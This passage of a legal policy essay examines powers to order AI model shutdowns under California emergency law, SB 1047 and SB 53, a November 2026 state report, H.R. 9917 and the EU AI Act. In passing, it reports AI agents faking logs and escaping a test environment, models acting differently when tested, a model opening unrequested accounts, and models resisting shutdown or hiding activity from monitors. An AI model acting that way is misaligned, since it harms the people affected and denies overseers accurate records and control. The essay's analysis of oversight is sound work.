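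A judge might find some of those replies less persuasive in the imagined case. If other models can already give the same dangerous information, withdrawing one may achieve little. But if a company's model breaks into computers, the company can't defend it by showing that other models could do the same. The lack of harm so far is also weak evidence against an order meant to prevent harm. The company's claim that its problem was narrow would matter more, because an expert could test it.

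The obvious test is to run the model with the fix in place and see whether it opens any accounts. If it did, the judge would know quickly that the fix had failed, but finding no accounts would be less conclusive, since a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Agents can also fake the company's logs, as OpenAI's agents did, so the judge would want records from the owners of the outside servers as well.

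Few judges could assess such material alone, but a federal judge can appoint an independent expert to examine the logs in confidence and hold a further hearing within days. Even a short delay can do harm, whichever way the judge rules in the meantime. If the model is off during a five-day wait for the expert's report, the company loses $500 million in revenue. If the model is on, and has a 5 percent chance of doing $10 billion of damage in that time, the expected damage is also $500 million. No judge would write an opinion in those terms, and the calculation leaves out deaths and the customers' own losses. But it shows that a governor does not have to prove that disaster is likely, provided that the possible harm is large and the evidence for it is more than speculation.

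On these facts, a careful judge would probably keep the worldwide service order in place for a few days, require the company to give its logs to an expert immediately, and reconsider when the expert reported. The judge would have less reason to keep the in-state access order, because it does so little to reduce the danger. If the company refused to hand over the logs, the judge could reasonably infer that the logs would not have helped the company's case.

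## Proposals for a specific power to shut down AI models

Many of the weaknesses in the three test orders come from the emergency statutes they rely on, which don't mention AI. California could remove some of those weaknesses by passing a statute specifically on shutting down AI models. The legislature passed such a bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026, his administration proposed something stronger.

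### From SB 1047 to the November recommendations

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not address who could order them to do so. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies controlled by others. Cloud companies would have needed a similar ability to shut down the machines used by very large customers, which would have helped a governor who had to turn to a developer's suppliers.

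California's SB 1047 would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the bill's rules and asked for an injunction. Otherwise, a developer with a working off switch could have decided for itself when to use it. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

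SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement. The California attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to publish required documents, report safety incidents or follow its own safety framework. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 and still refuse to shut down a dangerous model, unless its framework commits it to a shutdown.

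The Hugging Face break-in revived the idea. Executive Order N-9-26 asked for advice on four changes to state law, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists:

- an outside auditor, called an independent verification organization, working inside each frontier developer's offices;
- checks by such an auditor on the safety documents that developers file with the state;
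- a kill switch for frontier models, which an auditor would test continually; and
- a definition of "critical safety incident" that includes losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

The Government Operations Agency responded on November 18 with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how to design legal and regulatory systems for AI.

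### What the November report proposes

According to Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the state could order a shutdown if the danger is imminent and the developer "cannot or will not" contain it. Under that wording, the state would not have to argue about cyberterrorism or mutual aid regions. It would still have trouble showing that the danger was imminent if a copied model lay dormant.

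The words "cannot or will not" give the developer the first chance to act, so a company that withdrew its model when asked would never receive an order. The case of the San Francisco company is harder, because it says it has already contained its model and the governor's advisers doubt that claim. A bill should say who bears the burden of proof in that situation. One sensible rule would place it on the developer, which has the logs, and let the state act unless the developer could show an independent tester within a few hours that its fix works.

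An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it. This would largely solve the timing problem in state court, where a judge could otherwise block a 14-day order until it expired. It would help less in federal court, because no state statute can stop a federal judge from blocking an order that probably violates the US Constitution. A developer with a good First Amendment or Commerce Clause claim could still win a restraining order on the first day.

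Developers would also have to prepare layered containment protocols for outside auditors to verify. The layers would let officials order less than a full shutdown. For example, engineers might first cut an agent's access to outside computers, then withdraw the model from customers, and stop internal use only if both steps failed. A governor could name the layer in the order instead of guessing what the company's systems can do.

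The auditors may not be independent enough for this work. According to Johnson, Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers. The November report proposes that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, so that developers no longer choose who tests their off switch.

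It is still undecided which official would give the order. A governor can act fast and answers to voters, but may have quarreled with the company in public, which would invite a claim that the order was retaliation. The director of Cal OES already receives incident reports and manages emergency responses, though the office has little experience with AI. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed ballot initiative would instead create a state AI commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and delay some increases in a company's AI capabilities. A commission would have more expertise, but its members might have to meet and vote while a model was spreading. For the first days of an incident, the best choice seems to be the Cal OES director, acting on a signed technical finding.

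The report also recommends a standby power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. The state could use it once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. A cap would resemble the development order but apply to a kind of research rather than to one company's model. The report advises against imposing a cap now.

### Federal and European versions

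Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a federal shutdown bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The details below come from his July 13 draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The European Commission has had a comparable power since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

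| | California's recommendations | H.R. 9917 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | An incident that has already occurred, such as a loss of control | The Commission considers the step "necessary and appropriate" |
| Decision-maker | Undecided | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the federal cybersecurity agency | European Commission |
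| Review | By a court, while the order stays in force | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, without a stay; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | By the EU's courts, normally while the measure stays in force |
| Penalty | For legislators to set | Up to $20 million a day | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could act only after an incident, but the incident need not have injured anyone. An incident counts if a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage also counts. The San Francisco company's model has kept opening accounts that nobody asked for, which would very probably count.

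The bill fits the Hugging Face break-in less well, although that incident is the best argument for such a power. It excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer could argue that an unreleased model meets neither condition. California's November report avoids part of this problem by recommending that a company that spends heavily on AI research count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

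A company that received a federal order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then check. If the company asked the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model, so a company might have to go to court to end an order that the department had not revisited. Each of the three test orders, by contrast, ends automatically after 14 days.

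Even $20 million a day might not deter a large developer. If the San Francisco company earns $100 million a day from its model, defying a federal order for two weeks could cost it $280 million in fines and preserve $1.4 billion in revenue. The European maximum for a company of that size would be about $1.1 billion. The Secretary could assess the federal fine only after notice and a hearing. The bill's more useful threat is therefore a lawsuit by the US attorney general, since an executive who defied the resulting injunction could go to jail.

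The European power is closest to the in-state access order, because it controls what developers offer in the EU. It could protect the bank in Frankfurt from the model, but could not make the company stop serving the hospital in Ohio. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it has no close equivalent of the development order. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which suits a compliance dispute better than an emergency in which a model is already breaking into computers.

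### Why ask for a power the governor may already have

Newsom's request for legislation could mean that existing law does not let a governor shut down a model, or that the power exists but is too uncertain to rely on in a crisis.

In September, Newsom ordered a study of the kill switch instead of proclaiming an emergency. This is the best evidence of real doubt about the power, since a governor who was sure that section 8627 of the Emergency Services Act covered AI might have seen less need for a new law. But it is weak evidence of what Newsom thought he could do during an attack, because by September the Hugging Face attack was over and there was nothing obvious to shut down.

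The state's conduct in court suggests the opposite. In *Gallagher* and *Ghost Golf*, Newsom's lawyers defended a broad reading of section 8627 and won. An administration that believes it can close every miniature golf course in Fresno County would probably also believe it can stop a San Francisco company's engineers from running a model. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI and supports the recommendations, urged Newsom to call a special session or "use existing authorities", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). This is weak evidence that he could shut down a model without a new law, since AVERI did not name those authorities and was talking about all the recommendations, most of which have nothing to do with emergencies.

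Some of what Newsom wants would need a statute under any reading of current law. A governor can issue an emergency order only once an emergency exists, and by then it is too late to make a developer build an off switch or let an auditor test one. His request for legislation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that governors lack the power to order a shutdown. In California, uncertainty about that power explains the request better. A governor there can probably order a shutdown within the state but may not be able to order a developer to stop service worldwide. In New York, all three orders would need a statute.

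A developer would still quote the request in court as an admission. That should carry little weight, because courts interpret the 1970 Act by its text, not by a later governor's wishes. If the bill fails, that should not matter much either. The California Supreme Court said in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987) that unpassed bills have little value as evidence of legislative intent, and in the prison case a governor acted lawfully after legislators had rejected his proposals.

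### What a statute would cure

California's legislature could fix most of the problems that come from state law. It could define an AI emergency to include a loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone. It could specify that an order binds a company managed in California wherever its servers are, which would end the argument about "the area designated". It could replace the $1,000 fine with one large enough to deter AI developers, and require a prompt hearing, which the Emergency Services Act does not. A 48-hour reporting deadline and a wider definition of an incident would give officials a better chance of learning about a dangerous model before the danger had passed.

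None of these proposals would expand the state's power under the federal Constitution. If the dormant Commerce Clause bars California from controlling a sale from a Texas server to an Ohio customer, it bars the legislature as well as the governor. A statute that let officials suspend a model because of its opinions would violate the First Amendment, and the company could still bring a retaliation claim against an official who used a valid statute to punish it. Federal agencies that depend on the model would keep their immunity, and a president could still order the company to supply the military.

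A good statute could improve the state's chances on some of those points, though it would not settle them. Judges deferred to legislators in *Jacobson*, and they would probably defer more to findings from a legislature that had held hearings on AI than to one governor's hurried conclusions. Written standards would also make it easier to show that the state would have treated any other developer the same way.

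Passing an AI shutdown law carries a risk because, unlike the Emergency Services Act, it would clearly be one of the "State AI laws" that President Trump's December 2025 order targets. The original FRONTIER Act could also remove the auditors from California's plan. Legislators should therefore specify that the new power adds to the governor's existing ones. Otherwise, a developer would argue that the AI law had replaced the governor's general emergency powers, and if Congress later preempted the AI law, the governor might have neither.

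### Supporters, critics and the calendar

Supporters of the November report argue that companies should not decide for themselves when their models are too dangerous to run. Thomas Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project, which the California Assembly lists as a sponsor of SB 53. He praised the proposals to let the state issue emergency orders and require corrective action. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had expected the kill switch section to be silly and was pleasantly surprised by its advice on how the power should work. The governor's office selected these comments for a press release, so they do not show how experts in general reacted. Johnson also found some support in the industry from Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who welcomed the report's progress on independent evaluation.

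Some critics find the plan too vague, and others find it too timid. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post for risk managers, warns that a law can authorize a shutdown without settling what evidence triggers it, who may act, or whether anyone has tested the procedure. This criticism is fair, and a bill could address it. AI Special Session, a campaign for a special session, would go further than the report. Its *Newsom* argues that the cap on automated research must start now, because waiting until the danger is clear may be too late.

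That argument has some merit, since a standby power helps only if officials recognize the danger in time, and OpenAI's own staff missed it for weeks. But an immediate cap would impose a permanent rule on research before the state had auditors to measure what it was capping. It would also be harder to defend in court than a 14-day order based on something a model had done. Legislators should not delay the shutdown power while they debate the cap.

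Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Three days later, Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called a session. By December 1, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), he was saying that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills and that the laws could pass in the next few months. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development.

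The interest in a special session stems from a waiting period in the state constitution. In a regular session, neither house may act on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the members waive the rule. The new legislature meets on December 7, so a bill introduced that day could not normally be acted on until January 7, after Newsom has left office. A special session avoids that delay. Contrary to Newsom's suggestion, it would not by itself make the law take effect immediately, because an ordinary law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Only an urgency statute, which needs two-thirds of each house, can take effect at once. Such a statute may not create an office or change an office's duties, which is another reason to give the shutdown power to someone who already handles emergencies.

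As of December 5, Newsom had not called a special session and neither house had passed a shutdown bill. He plans to issue another executive order in the week of December 7 so that agencies can prepare for the new laws before they pass. Such an order can speed up their work but cannot give them power over a developer. The decision to call a special session is now more likely to be Becerra's. He has called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, but he has not said which official should hold that authority or whether it should extend to a model's users outside California.

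Lieu, who has just joined the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to enact shutdown powers before the session ends. Otherwise, H.R. 9917 will lapse on January 3, 2027, the day before Becerra takes office.
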